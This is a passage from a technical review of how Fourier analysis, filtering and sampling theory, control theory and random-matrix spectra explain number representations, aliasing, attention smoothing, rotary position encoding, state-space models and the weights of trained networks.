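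They also looked at wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals they could not inspect. Every wrong answer was off by a multiple of 10, which they took as a hint of the same mechanism. This is weak evidence, since a mistake in carrying a digit also puts the answer off by a multiple of 10. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in language models.

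### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied, without fine-tuning, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which each have six to eight billion weights. They proposed that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle make a helix, so they call the nine-coordinate shape a generalised helix. They included the period of 100 partly because we write numbers in base 10.

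To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they ran it on problems such as a′ + b, replaced its activations for a′ with activations for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. The real activations raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, and the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Using the nine directions along which the activations vary most, found by principal component analysis, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the shape's flexibility alone does not explain the good fit.

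Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14–18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the problems right. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance.

These shares apply to problems that GPT-J can solve, from a set on which it scored 80.5%. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the principal components. The helix for a + b also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. Nobody has isolated the central step, in which the network multiplies sines and cosines. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find it in GPT-J, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had the same problem in a one-layer network.

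### A spike in the spectrum is not enough

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily a spectrum can mislead. It found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every model it examined, including models much older than the transformer. It found the same spikes in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. The counts are periodic because people write some numbers, such as round ones, more often than others.

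They next trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on embeddings from a transformer with 300 million weights. An LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, had a larger spike at period 10 after training on the same text, but the probe did no better than chance on its embeddings.

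A toy embedding shows how this can happen. It represents each number from 0 to 99 as its last digit plus B times its tens digit. With B = 0.01, the number 12 becomes 2.01 and 3 becomes 3.00, so the last digit is easy to read. With B = 1, both become 3 and can't be told apart. The Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same for both values of B, because it depends only on the average position of the numbers that share a last digit, not on how widely they scatter around it. Fu and colleagues proved that this power is necessary but never sufficient for a linear probe to work.

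They also scrambled the training text, replacing every number with one drawn at random from the text's overall distribution of numbers. The spikes survived, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. This is a good null model that earlier studies lacked. Fu and colleagues list Nanda's paper and their own from 2024 among those that inferred too much from spectra. That seems too harsh, since both studies also included ablations, which test directly whether the network uses the waves. The criticism does apply to any claim that two models work alike because their spectra look alike. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe detects either, although a model pretrained on the original text later learned to add long numbers markedly faster than one pretrained on the scrambled text.

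### Why do waves form?

Waves tend to appear where a problem looks the same after a shift. Suppose the words for the four seasons occur together in text with strength 1 for a season and itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These strengths depend only on the distance between seasons, so the eigenvectors of the table of strengths are waves. The constant pattern has eigenvalue 2, the once-a-year waves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) have eigenvalue 1, and the fastest wave has eigenvalue 0. A model that uses the two once-a-year waves as coordinates places the seasons on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1).

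*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for word embeddings, simple models that learn only from which words occur near each other. With one free parameter, the distance over which co-occurrence fades, the theory predicts the size of every wave. It predicts that the months form a circle and historical years form an open, rippled curve, and both shapes match embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Large language models show similar shapes, though the proof does not cover them.

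When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months, the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which has another meaning). Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also associated with certain times of year, and this is enough to recover the order of the months.

Training on arithmetic can also produce periodic features. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers were long enough to take up several tokens of three digits each, every output token was a sum modulo 1,000, and the models learned the familiar periods of 2, 5 and 10. When each number fitted in a single token, no modular reduction was needed, and what the models learned varied with the random seed and the training algorithm. The periods also depended on the number base. Training in base 15 produced periods of 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16 produced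 no readable ones.

A symmetry explains why waves would solve a task, but not whether training finds that solution, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) worked out how training finds it in two-layer networks that square their hidden activations and start from very small weights. The neurons first turn slowly towards whichever wave would most reduce the remaining error. Then some of them grow quickly, the loss drops, and the process repeats for the next wave. The network learns the waves in order of their size in the list of numbers that encodes the inputs, so it can learn a fast wave before a slow one, unlike in spectral bias.

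*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended this to longer sums and to any finite group, a set of reversible operations such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. For a sum of m numbers modulo p, its two-layer solution needs (m + 1) · 2^(m−1) · ⌊p/2⌋ neurons, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For p = 113, that is 336 neurons for two numbers and over 300,000 for ten. The scaling agreed with 2,205 training runs. But the networks train on every possible input, so no inputs are held out and the theory cannot explain grokking.

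It also assumes that one wave is stronger than all the others, but in Nanda and colleagues' set-up, where each number is a separate symbol, all the waves are equally strong in the encoding. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, with the random starting weights determining which one dominates. This may be why a set like 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 looks arbitrary.

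*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) derives the waves from training's tendency to widen the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that an earlier analysis assumes the pattern it should explain, because it splits the weights into waves from the outset. The 2026 paper tries to derive the waves from the training examples instead.

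### Other algorithms, other data

Two networks can use the same waves in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that some small transformers do modular addition without the angle-adding method above, which it named the Clock. The alternative, the Pizza, begins by adding the two embeddings:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

This contains the sum of the angles, but halved and multiplied by an unwanted factor that depends on their difference, and the rest of the network has to correct both. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite later work showing that the MLP recovers the full angle by a form of numerical integration. A Fourier transform of the embeddings shows a few sharp frequencies for both the Clock and the Pizza, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a language model combines.

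A model does not necessarily use a circle that researchers find inside it. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months, although a model could in principle work out "five months after November" by moving around the circle that the months form.

A bigger limitation is that this kind of Fourier analysis requires the things it compares to have a known order or position. Numbers, months and years have an order, and US states have positions on a map. Most words have neither, so it is unclear what a wave across "justice", "gravel" and "because" would mean. Karkada and colleagues' theory covers concepts that vary continuously, and they say that the geometry of hierarchies, such as kinds of animals, remains unexplained. For most of what a language model represents, researchers therefore use methods that don't require an order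 or position, such as sparse autoencoders, which are designed to split each activation into a few features.

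## What do filtering and sampling theory explain about network architectures?

Each word has a position in its text, just as each pixel has a position in its image, and many network layers combine values from different positions. Engineers have long studied such operations as filters, and their theory applies best to layers that apply the same operation at every position and for every input.

### Filters and samples

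A filter replaces each value in a sequence with a weighted sum of the values around it. If the weights are the same at every position, the filter is linear and time-invariant (LTI). For example, averaging each value with the next leaves the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 unchanged but turns 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. Waves of intermediate frequency shrink by intermediate amounts. This filter is low-pass because it keeps slow waves and suppresses fast ones. A filter's frequency response is how much it scales and delays waves of each frequency. An LTI filter can resize or delay a wave but can't change its frequency, so the frequency response describes the filter completely.

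According to the sampling theorem, samples taken at regular intervals determine a signal exactly if it contains only frequencies below half the sampling rate. A faster wave produces the same samples as some slower one, an effect called aliasing. If you keep every second value of 1, −1, 1, −1, you get 1, 1, which looks like a constant. If you start one place later, you get −1, −1. The textbook remedy is to apply a low-pass filter before discarding samples.

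### Aliasing in image networks

Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image, so each convolution is LTI until the nonlinearity. Moving an object by a pixel can still affect the output more than many people assumed, because these networks also shrink the image several times, usually without a low-pass filter. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the problem using max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. With non-overlapping windows of two, the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one place, it becomes 1, 1, 1, 1.

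Zhang split max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding half the results, and put a small blur between them. The two outputs above become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other. Measurements inside a VGG network confirmed that downsampling causes the problem. Before the first downsampling step, shifting the image shifted the activations by the same amount. After it, this held only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each later downsampling step doubled that multiple.

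The blur made ResNet50, a widely used network, up to 2.1 percentage points more likely to give two shifted copies of an image the same label. The test used ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Doubling the number of layers added only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which sampling theory had not predicted, since a blur removes information. Zhang attributes this gain to regularisation.

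Training on shifted images achieves much of the same effect as blurring. In Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, VGG gave shifted copies of an image the same label 88.1% of the time without this training and 96.6% with it. The widest blur raised these figures to 98.1% and 98.8%, but it slightly lowered accuracy when the network was also trained on shifted images.

Blurring doesn't make a network fully insensitive to shifts. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that for images unlike the training data, a one-pixel shift can still change the blurred network's top prediction up to 20% of the time. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses the activations to choose which samples to keep, which guarantees exact invariance without a blur for shifts that wrap around the edge of the image. So aliasing and sensitivity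 to shifts are related, but a network can be insensitive to shifts even if it still has aliasing.

The effects of aliasing are easier to see in networks that generate images. In videos made with StyleGAN2, which generates realistic faces, hair and fur seemed to stay fixed to the screen while the head moved. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) traced this to two sources of aliasing. The first is the filters used to enlarge the image, which leave a faint trace of the pixel grid that later layers can amplify and use as a coordinate system. The second is the nonlinearities, because the sharp corner in a ReLU creates arbitrarily high frequencies.

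Karras and colleagues redesigned the generator as if it worked on continuous signals. They used much stronger low-pass filters, and at each nonlinearity they doubled the resolution, applied the function, filtered the result and reduced the resolution again. To test the design, they shifted the generator's input and compared the output with a shifted copy of the original output. The agreement rose from 16 to 63 decibels, so the squared error fell by a factor of about 50,000. Some intermediate versions produced worse images, but the final image quality was slightly better than StyleGAN2's. At full resolution, training took 42% more computing time, or 103% more for a version that also handled rotation.

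This is a good example of an old theory applied in detail, since it identified each faulty operation and the repair worked. Some faults remained. Teeth did not move correctly when a head turned, which Karras and colleagues suspect comes from the second network that judges the images during training. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) reports banding on the skin in nearly every inspected sample from the new generator. The design also relies on smooth training images, so it conflicts with pixel art, whose jagged edges are intentional.

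Newer architectures still have this problem. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, the outputs of the resizing steps, nonlinearities and attention layers don't shift along with their inputs. Many forecasting transformers cut a time series into patches and embed each patch as one token. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found that a model with patches of 16 values did much worse on fast waves than one with patches of a single value. Patches that don't line up with a repeating pattern can also cause aliasing. Larger patches suit many standard benchmarks, where slow trends dominate, but can hurt forecasts of chaotic systems, where small, fast changes determine what happens next.

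### Does attention make tokens alike?

An attention head replaces each token's activations with a weighted average of activations from many tokens, then multiplies the result by a matrix. The softmax function produces the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Unlike a convolution's weights, they depend on the input.

Suppose two tokens have the values 3 and 1, and each gives weight 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. One attention layer changes the values to 2.5 and 1.5. The average stays at 2 while the difference halves, and in this sense attention is a low-pass filter. After ten such layers, the difference is about 0.002.

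Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that repeatedly applying any softmax attention matrix removes everything except the component that all tokens share. They call that component the zero frequency and everything else high frequency. The proof uses a standard theorem about positive matrices and doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. The Fourier language is therefore mostly a way of describing the result, which doesn't show that attention removes fast waves before slow ones.

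Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had already argued that the collapse is much faster than repeated averaging suggests. As tokens become alike, their attention weights do too, which speeds up the mixing. The paper's bound on the remaining difference between tokens shrinks doubly exponentially with depth, because each layer roughly cubes that difference once it is small. Wang and colleagues question whether the assumptions in the proof are complete. In experiments, though, Dong and colleagues saw rapid collapse in standard transformers after removing the MLPs and the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

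Real transformers have residual connections, which change this calculation. Let h be the factor by which the head's matrix multiplies the averaged values. In the example above, each layer then multiplies the average by 1 + h and the difference by 1 + 0.5h. With h = 1 these factors are 2 and 1.5, so the difference grows but becomes smaller relative to the average. With h = −0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.75, so the tokens become less alike relative to their average.

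Wang and colleagues calculated how much residual connections slow the loss of high frequencies, but concluded that deeper layers inevitably dilute them. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that the outcome depends on the eigenvalues of the head's matrix, as in the example. Their theory uses the same attention and weights in every layer and omits normalisation and MLPs, but trained models also varied. With depth, tokens became more alike in four ImageNet models, less alike in a small model trained on CIFAR, and alternately more and less alike in a language model.

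Wang and colleagues tested two remedies that let a network amplify the differences between tokens. The remedies raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 12-layer transformer from 79.8% to as much as 80.9%, and of a 24-layer one from 80.5% to 81.3%. Others had reported 81.0% for the unmodified 24-layer network, so part of its gain may come from a weak baseline. If smoothing over many layers were the main obstacle, the remedies should also have helped the deeper network more, but its gain was smaller.

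Large language models show this tendency, but only to a limited extent. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) studied four models, including LLaMA3-8B, in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. In most heads, making the attention weights more uniform made the tokens more similar. But many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. If that token contributes almost nothing to the output, the head is effectively switched off and does not mix tokens. A head could also avoid mixing by having each token attend only to itself, but Súkeník and colleagues show that a sink usually needs smaller learned weights.

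Some smoothing seems to be useful. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) replaced the weighted average in some heads with the difference between each token and its average. Taking this difference is a high-pass operation on its own, but the learned matrix can reverse its sign and pull tokens towards the average. The change increased smoothing and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.45% to as much as 82.73%. It also slightly but consistently improved language models with up to 1.45 billion weights. In image classification, all the patches of a photograph share one label, so it makes sense for their representations to converge.

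### Rotary encoding and longer texts

An average is the same in any order, so a transformer needs some way to encode where each token is. Most large language models use rotary position encoding, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. Before attention compares two tokens, rotary encoding splits each token's list of numbers into pairs, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If one pair turns by θ per token and both tokens start with (1, 0) in that pair, then at positions m and n the pair contributes cos((m − n)θ) to the attention score. Moving both tokens by the same amount doesn't change the score, so rotary encoding gives attention scores the shift-invariance that LTI filters have.

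Each pair has its own frequency. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs, and in the original scheme pair i turns by 10,000^(−(i−1)/64) radians per token. The score as a function of distance is therefore a sum of 64 waves whose frequencies are fixed in advance and whose sizes depend on the two tokens.

The slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn. If the training texts are 4,096 tokens long, 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn, and the slowest turns only 27 degrees. In a text of 32,768 tokens, it turns 217 degrees. The model was never trained on such angles, and its predictions typically fail well before that length.

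Chen and colleagues proposed position interpolation in 2023. To handle text eight times longer, it divides every position by eight, which brings all the angles back into the trained range. The method extended the context window of LLaMA models to 32,768 tokens with up to 1,000 further training steps. Dividing by eight also slows the fastest pair from 57 degrees per token to 7, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart.

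YaRN, which Peng and colleagues published the same year, treats the frequencies differently. It leaves pairs alone if they turn more than 32 times in the training window, slows them by the full factor if they turn less than once, and blends the two rules in between. For the example above, it leaves 21 pairs unchanged, slows 18 by a factor of eight, and partly slows the other 25:

| Pair | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Tokens per turn, original | With position interpolation | With YaRN |
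|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 652 | 6.3 | 50 | 6.3 |
| 33 | 6.5 | 628 | 5,030 | 2,240 |
| 64 | 0.08 | 54,400 | 435,000 | 435,000 |

YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a constant, about 1.46 in this case, to sharpen the attention weights, which otherwise spread out over the larger number of tokens. Peng and colleagues reported that YaRN needed a tenth as much training text as earlier methods. This supports the frequency account, although they chose the cut-offs of 1 and 32 by experiment.

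These methods remain in use, often in combination. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 while training on texts of 32,768 tokens, then used YaRN and a method that splits attention into chunks to handle texts four times longer. With the larger base and 128 dimensions per head, the slowest rotation takes about five million tokens to complete a turn. OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) use YaRN to reach 131,072 tokens. Meta's Llama 4 (2025) omits position encoding from some of its layers. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), Gelberg and colleagues removed the encoding from every layer after pretraining, then briefly retrained the model. Rotary frequencies may therefore matter more for learning to use positions than for using them afterwards.

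### State-space models

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, which is expensive for long texts. State-space models keep a running summary of fixed size instead. Control engineers have used the same equations since the 1960s to describe machines and circuits:

x_k = A x_{k−1} + B u_k

y_k = C x_k

Here u_k is the input at step k, x_k is the state (the summary) and y_k is the output. If A, B and C are fixed, the system is LTI, and an input j steps in the past contributes to the output with weight C Aʲ B. The state equation is therefore also a filter with a long memory. Its transfer function collects these weights in one formula:

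H(z) = C (I − A z⁻¹)⁻¹ B

I is the identity matrix, and setting z to e^(iω) gives the response at frequency ω. If A = 0.9, B = 0.1 and C = 1, a constant input passes unchanged, because 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The highest-frequency input shrinks to 0.1/(1 + 0.9), or about 5% of its size. The system is stable if every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1, because the effect of old inputs then fades.

S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré published in 2021, uses several ideas from control theory and signal processing. It converts a continuous-time system to discrete steps with a standard engineering formula. Its initial A comes from a method for summarising a signal's history with polynomials. Because the system is LTI, S4 can compute its filter by evaluating the transfer function at a set of frequencies and taking an inverse Fourier transform. It can then process a whole sequence at once. S4 was the first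 model to solve Path-X, a benchmark that requires following a line through an image presented as a sequence of 16,384 pixels.

An LTI system treats every input alike, however, so it can't retain a name while ignoring a comma. Gu and Dao's Mamba (2023) makes B, C and the size of the time step depend on the current token. The state fades quickly over a long step and persists over a short one. On a task that requires copying certain tokens and skipping the rest, this change alone raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%.

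The change also removes the transfer function. The weight on an old input now depends on the tokens since then as well as on the distance, so no single list of weights describes the filter. The system can also create new frequencies, which no LTI system can do. For example, if B equals the input, then B times the input is the input squared, and the square of cos(ωt) is ½ + ½cos(2ωt), a constant plus a wave of twice the original frequency. Mamba's output is a sum over earlier tokens with weights that depend on the input, much like attention. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) accordingly examines Mamba and transformers together for attention sinks and for the tendency of tokens to become alike.

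Part of the classical theory still applies to Mamba, whose matrix A is diagonal with negative entries in continuous time. Each step multiplies each part of the state by the corresponding entry of exp(ΔA), which is between 0 and 1 for any positive step size Δ. For any text, a disturbance to one layer's state therefore shrinks if the later inputs to that layer stay the same. This doesn't guarantee that the whole network is stable, because a disturbance in one layer changes the inputs to the next.

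Model reduction has also carried over from control engineering to state space models. In an LTI system, a direction of the state matters only if inputs can excite it and it affects the output. Control engineers measure both with Hankel singular values, and they can remove the directions with small values with an error of at most twice the sum of the values removed. Chahine, Nazari and colleagues applied this during training in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025). Their models started large and shrank as they learned, which sped up training and preserved abilities that models trained at the smaller size did not learn. The method can be extended to input-dependent models like Mamba, but the classical error bound requires fixed matrices.

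Mamba-3 (2026) brings back two more classical ideas: a more accurate formula for converting continuous time to discrete steps, and states that can rotate as well as fade. With rotation, a state can track whether the input so far contains an odd or even number of 1s by making a half-turn at each 1. This is difficult for a state that only fades. The paper shows that these rotations are equivalent to a rotary encoding whose angles depend on the tokens.

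## What do the singular values of trained weight matrices show?

Control engineers shrink a state-space model by keeping its large singular values and discarding the small ones. In a trained weight matrix, the size of a singular value alone does not show whether it reflects what the network has learned, because a matrix of random numbers also has large and small singular values. Researchers therefore compare the spectrum with a null model, the Marchenko–Pastur law.

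### The Marchenko–Pastur law

If the entries of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/4,096, an input of length 1 chosen in advance produces 4,096 outputs that each have variance 1/4,096, so the output's length is also close to 1. The singular directions, however, depend on the matrix, and some happen to align with the noise in a way that makes the output noticeably longer or shorter than the input.

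The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, gives the range. For N rows, M columns and entries with standard deviation σ, the singular values lie between

σ(√N − √M) and σ(√N + √M)

Here σ is 1/64, √N is 64 and √M is 32, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.5. The law also gives the density of singular values at each point s between them, which for this matrix is

p(s) = (4/πs) √((1.5² − s²)(s² − 0.5²))

This mass of values is called the bulk. The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices, but with 1,024 columns the upper edge varies by about 1%. Independent entries would therefore almost never produce a singular value of 2. In a square matrix the lower edge is 0, so only rectangular matrices can have outliers below the bulk.

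### When does a pattern become visible?

Suppose training adds a single pattern θuvᵀ to this noise, where u and v are vectors of length 1. The pattern sends the input direction v to the output direction u and stretches it by θ. On its own, it would have one nonzero singular value, θ.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché showed in 2005, for a closely related kind of matrix, that a pattern does not affect the largest eigenvalue until its strength passes a threshold. For the matrix above, the threshold is σ(NM)^¼, or 0.71. Beyond it, the largest singular value is

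s = √((1 + θ²)(¼ + θ²)) / θ

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Cosine between its input direction and v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.51 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.96 |

A pattern of strength 1, spread evenly over the matrix, changes each weight by only 1/2,048, while the noise is typically 32 times larger. The pattern can still show up in the spectrum because it is consistent across four million weights.

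A pattern of strength 0.5, however, produces no outlier, and neither do ten such patterns in perpendicular directions. A network could rely on all ten while the largest singular values of its weight matrix looked like those of an untrained matrix. The absence of outliers is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing.

### Which transformer matrices leave the bulk?

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares the Marchenko–Pastur law with the singular values of weight matrices in the language models BERT, a 410-million-weight version of Pythia, and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The query and key matrices in a transformer determine the attention weights between tokens, the value matrix transforms the tokens before they are averaged with those weights, and the attention-output matrix combines the results from all the heads.

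In every model, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, whose singular values stayed close to the random bulk. In the middle blocks of Pythia and Llama, the key and value matrices also had large outliers. Pythia's value matrices had many more large outliers in block 20 than in block 2, near the input. Pythia's MLP matrices had outliers on both sides of the bulk.

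To check that the outliers reflect the data, Staats and colleagues compared each matrix's input directions with the main directions along which the layer's activations vary. In one BERT matrix with 768 input dimensions, the outlying directions had overlaps above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. For a random direction, the best of 768 comparisons would be around 0.12. The overlap fell sharply inside the bulk. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values began to match the data within 1,000 training steps, and those with the smallest singular values much later.

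They then took all of Pythia's matrices of one type and deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time. Removing the largest tenth always did a lot of damage. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle, so keeping only the directions with the largest singular values would discard some useful ones. A small singular value can be useful because it suppresses one direction of the input relative to the others.

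Another experiment fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning barely affected the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through these small values, and they suggest that pruning an aligned model might remove its alignment. The experiment does not establish this, because only the model pruned before fine-tuning had a chance to repair the damage. A brief second round of fine-tuning after the later pruning would help separate the two explanations.

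### How do outliers form during training?

For a single training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is a pattern of the form uvᵀ, where the two vectors are the layer's input activations and the error signal at its outputs. Each training step therefore adds a few patterns to the random starting weights. If successive steps add similar patterns, their combined strength can pass the threshold.

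The training settings determine whether this happens. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained the same two-layer network on the same artificial task in four ways. The target depended mainly on one hidden direction in a 1,000-dimensional input. Adam, in the table below, is a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

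| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | Unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | Bulk and one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |
| Fixed-kernel model, for comparison | – | 0.319 | – |

The two networks with an unchanged bulk did worse than the model with a fixed neural tangent kernel, which can't learn new features. Wang and colleagues also varied the learning rate of SGD and found that the largest eigenvalue stayed at the edge of the bulk until the learning rate passed a threshold. Above that threshold, an outlier appeared, and its direction lined up with the hidden direction in the target. They trained every network in this comparison until its training loss was below 0.00001, so unfinished training doesn't explain the lack of an outlier at low learning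 rates.

They proved part of this for networks that are wide enough relative to the data, when only the first layer is trained and the learning rate is not too large. As such a network grows, the total change in its weights becomes negligible compared with the total size of the starting weights. A change that small can push a few singular values out of the bulk but cannot reshape the bulk itself.

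The classical threshold assumes the pattern is independent of the noise. Training violates this assumption because the activations and error signals both pass through the random starting weights. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) derived a replacement that accounts for this dependence and predicts when each outlier leaves the bulk. The predictions closely matched the outliers in a tanh network with three hidden layers.

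The equations often take too much computation to solve for realistic image networks, so Lauditi and colleagues tested only the theory's qualitative predictions. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the bulk stayed in place while a few outliers left it, with similar results at widths of 256 and 2,048. But on ImageNet, the bulk itself shifted towards smaller values and grew a tail beyond its old upper edge. The change was even larger in GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens.

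The likely reason is the number of outputs. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, while a language model with layers only 768 units wide may choose among 50,000 tokens. Each output contributes its own pattern, and this many patterns fill the whole matrix. A toy linear network reproduces the effect, although the analysis covers only one training step.

This complicates the results on Pythia and Llama, because Staats and colleagues fitted σ to each trained matrix, which corrects for weights that have shrunk overall but not for a bulk that has changed shape. The edge of the bulk in a language model is therefore only a rough guide to where the noise ends.

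### Heavy tails and the exponent α

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney based their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, on spectra that have no clear edge. According to the theory, good training builds correlations of many sizes into a weight matrix W, and these turn the upper end of its spectrum into a power law. The spectrum here is the set of eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values of W divided by its number of rows, N. In the tail, their density is proportional to λ^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling λ divides the density by 4 when α = 2 and by 16 when α = 4.

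In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) note that individual weights in trained networks have no power-law tail, so the heavy tail in the spectrum must come from correlations between weights. They report that the tail's power-law exponent, α, falls between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks, and they treat values below 2 as a warning of overfitting.

To measure α, WeightWatcher, the open-source tool for these analyses, chooses a starting point λ₀ for the tail and applies a standard formula to the n eigenvalues beyond it:

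α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀)

The fitting procedure tries many starting points for the tail and keeps the one whose power law stays closest to the data. The fitted exponent α depends heavily on this choice. If the tail starts at 1 and contains the eigenvalues 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, then α is 2.0. If it starts at 2, three eigenvalues remain and α is 3.0. Real tails have more eigenvalues, but α still depends on where they start. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer of VGG19 with two almost equally good starting points, and say that such cases are not uncommon. In tests on random matrices with a known power law, the fitted α also depended on the matrix's shape, so differences in α between layers of different shapes may have nothing to do with training.

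SETOL (Semi-Empirical Theory of Learning) is an attempt to explain why α should matter. It models each layer as a student matrix that imitates a teacher matrix, and calculates the expected quality of the imitation from the measured spectrum. According to the theory, an ideal layer has α = 2 and the eigenvalues in its tail multiply to 1. Martin and Hinrichs report that these two conditions coincide closely in a small three-layer network and in large pretrained ones.

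That agreement is less impressive because the second condition depends on an adjustable choice, the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight in this example multiplies the product by 64 and leaves α unchanged. SETOL is also semi-empirical in that it takes the spectrum as an input and does not predict which spectrum training will produce.

### Does α predict accuracy?

In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) studied more than 50 pretrained image networks from 15 architectures. For each network, they computed α̂, the average over layers of α log λ_max, where λ_max is a layer's largest eigenvalue. Within many series of related networks, those with lower α̂ tended to have higher test accuracy. If this held generally, anyone could compare published models without their data.

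They also argued that α log λ_max is approximately the logarithm of the sum of the squared weights. If so, α̂ may be little more than a measure of how large the weights are. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, provide the comparison needed to check this. Mahoney is one of the authors, so these are not the results of a hostile critic. The table gives rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy. All four metrics are supposed to be lower in better models, so −1 would be a perfect prediction. (Dropout switches off random units during training.)

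| Metric | Older weights (ResNet, VGG, DenseNet) | Current weights (convolutional, no dropout) | Models with dropout | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | −0.88 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.17 |
| α̂ | −0.87 | 0.53 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| α | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.77 |
| Free energy of the last layer | 0.48 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

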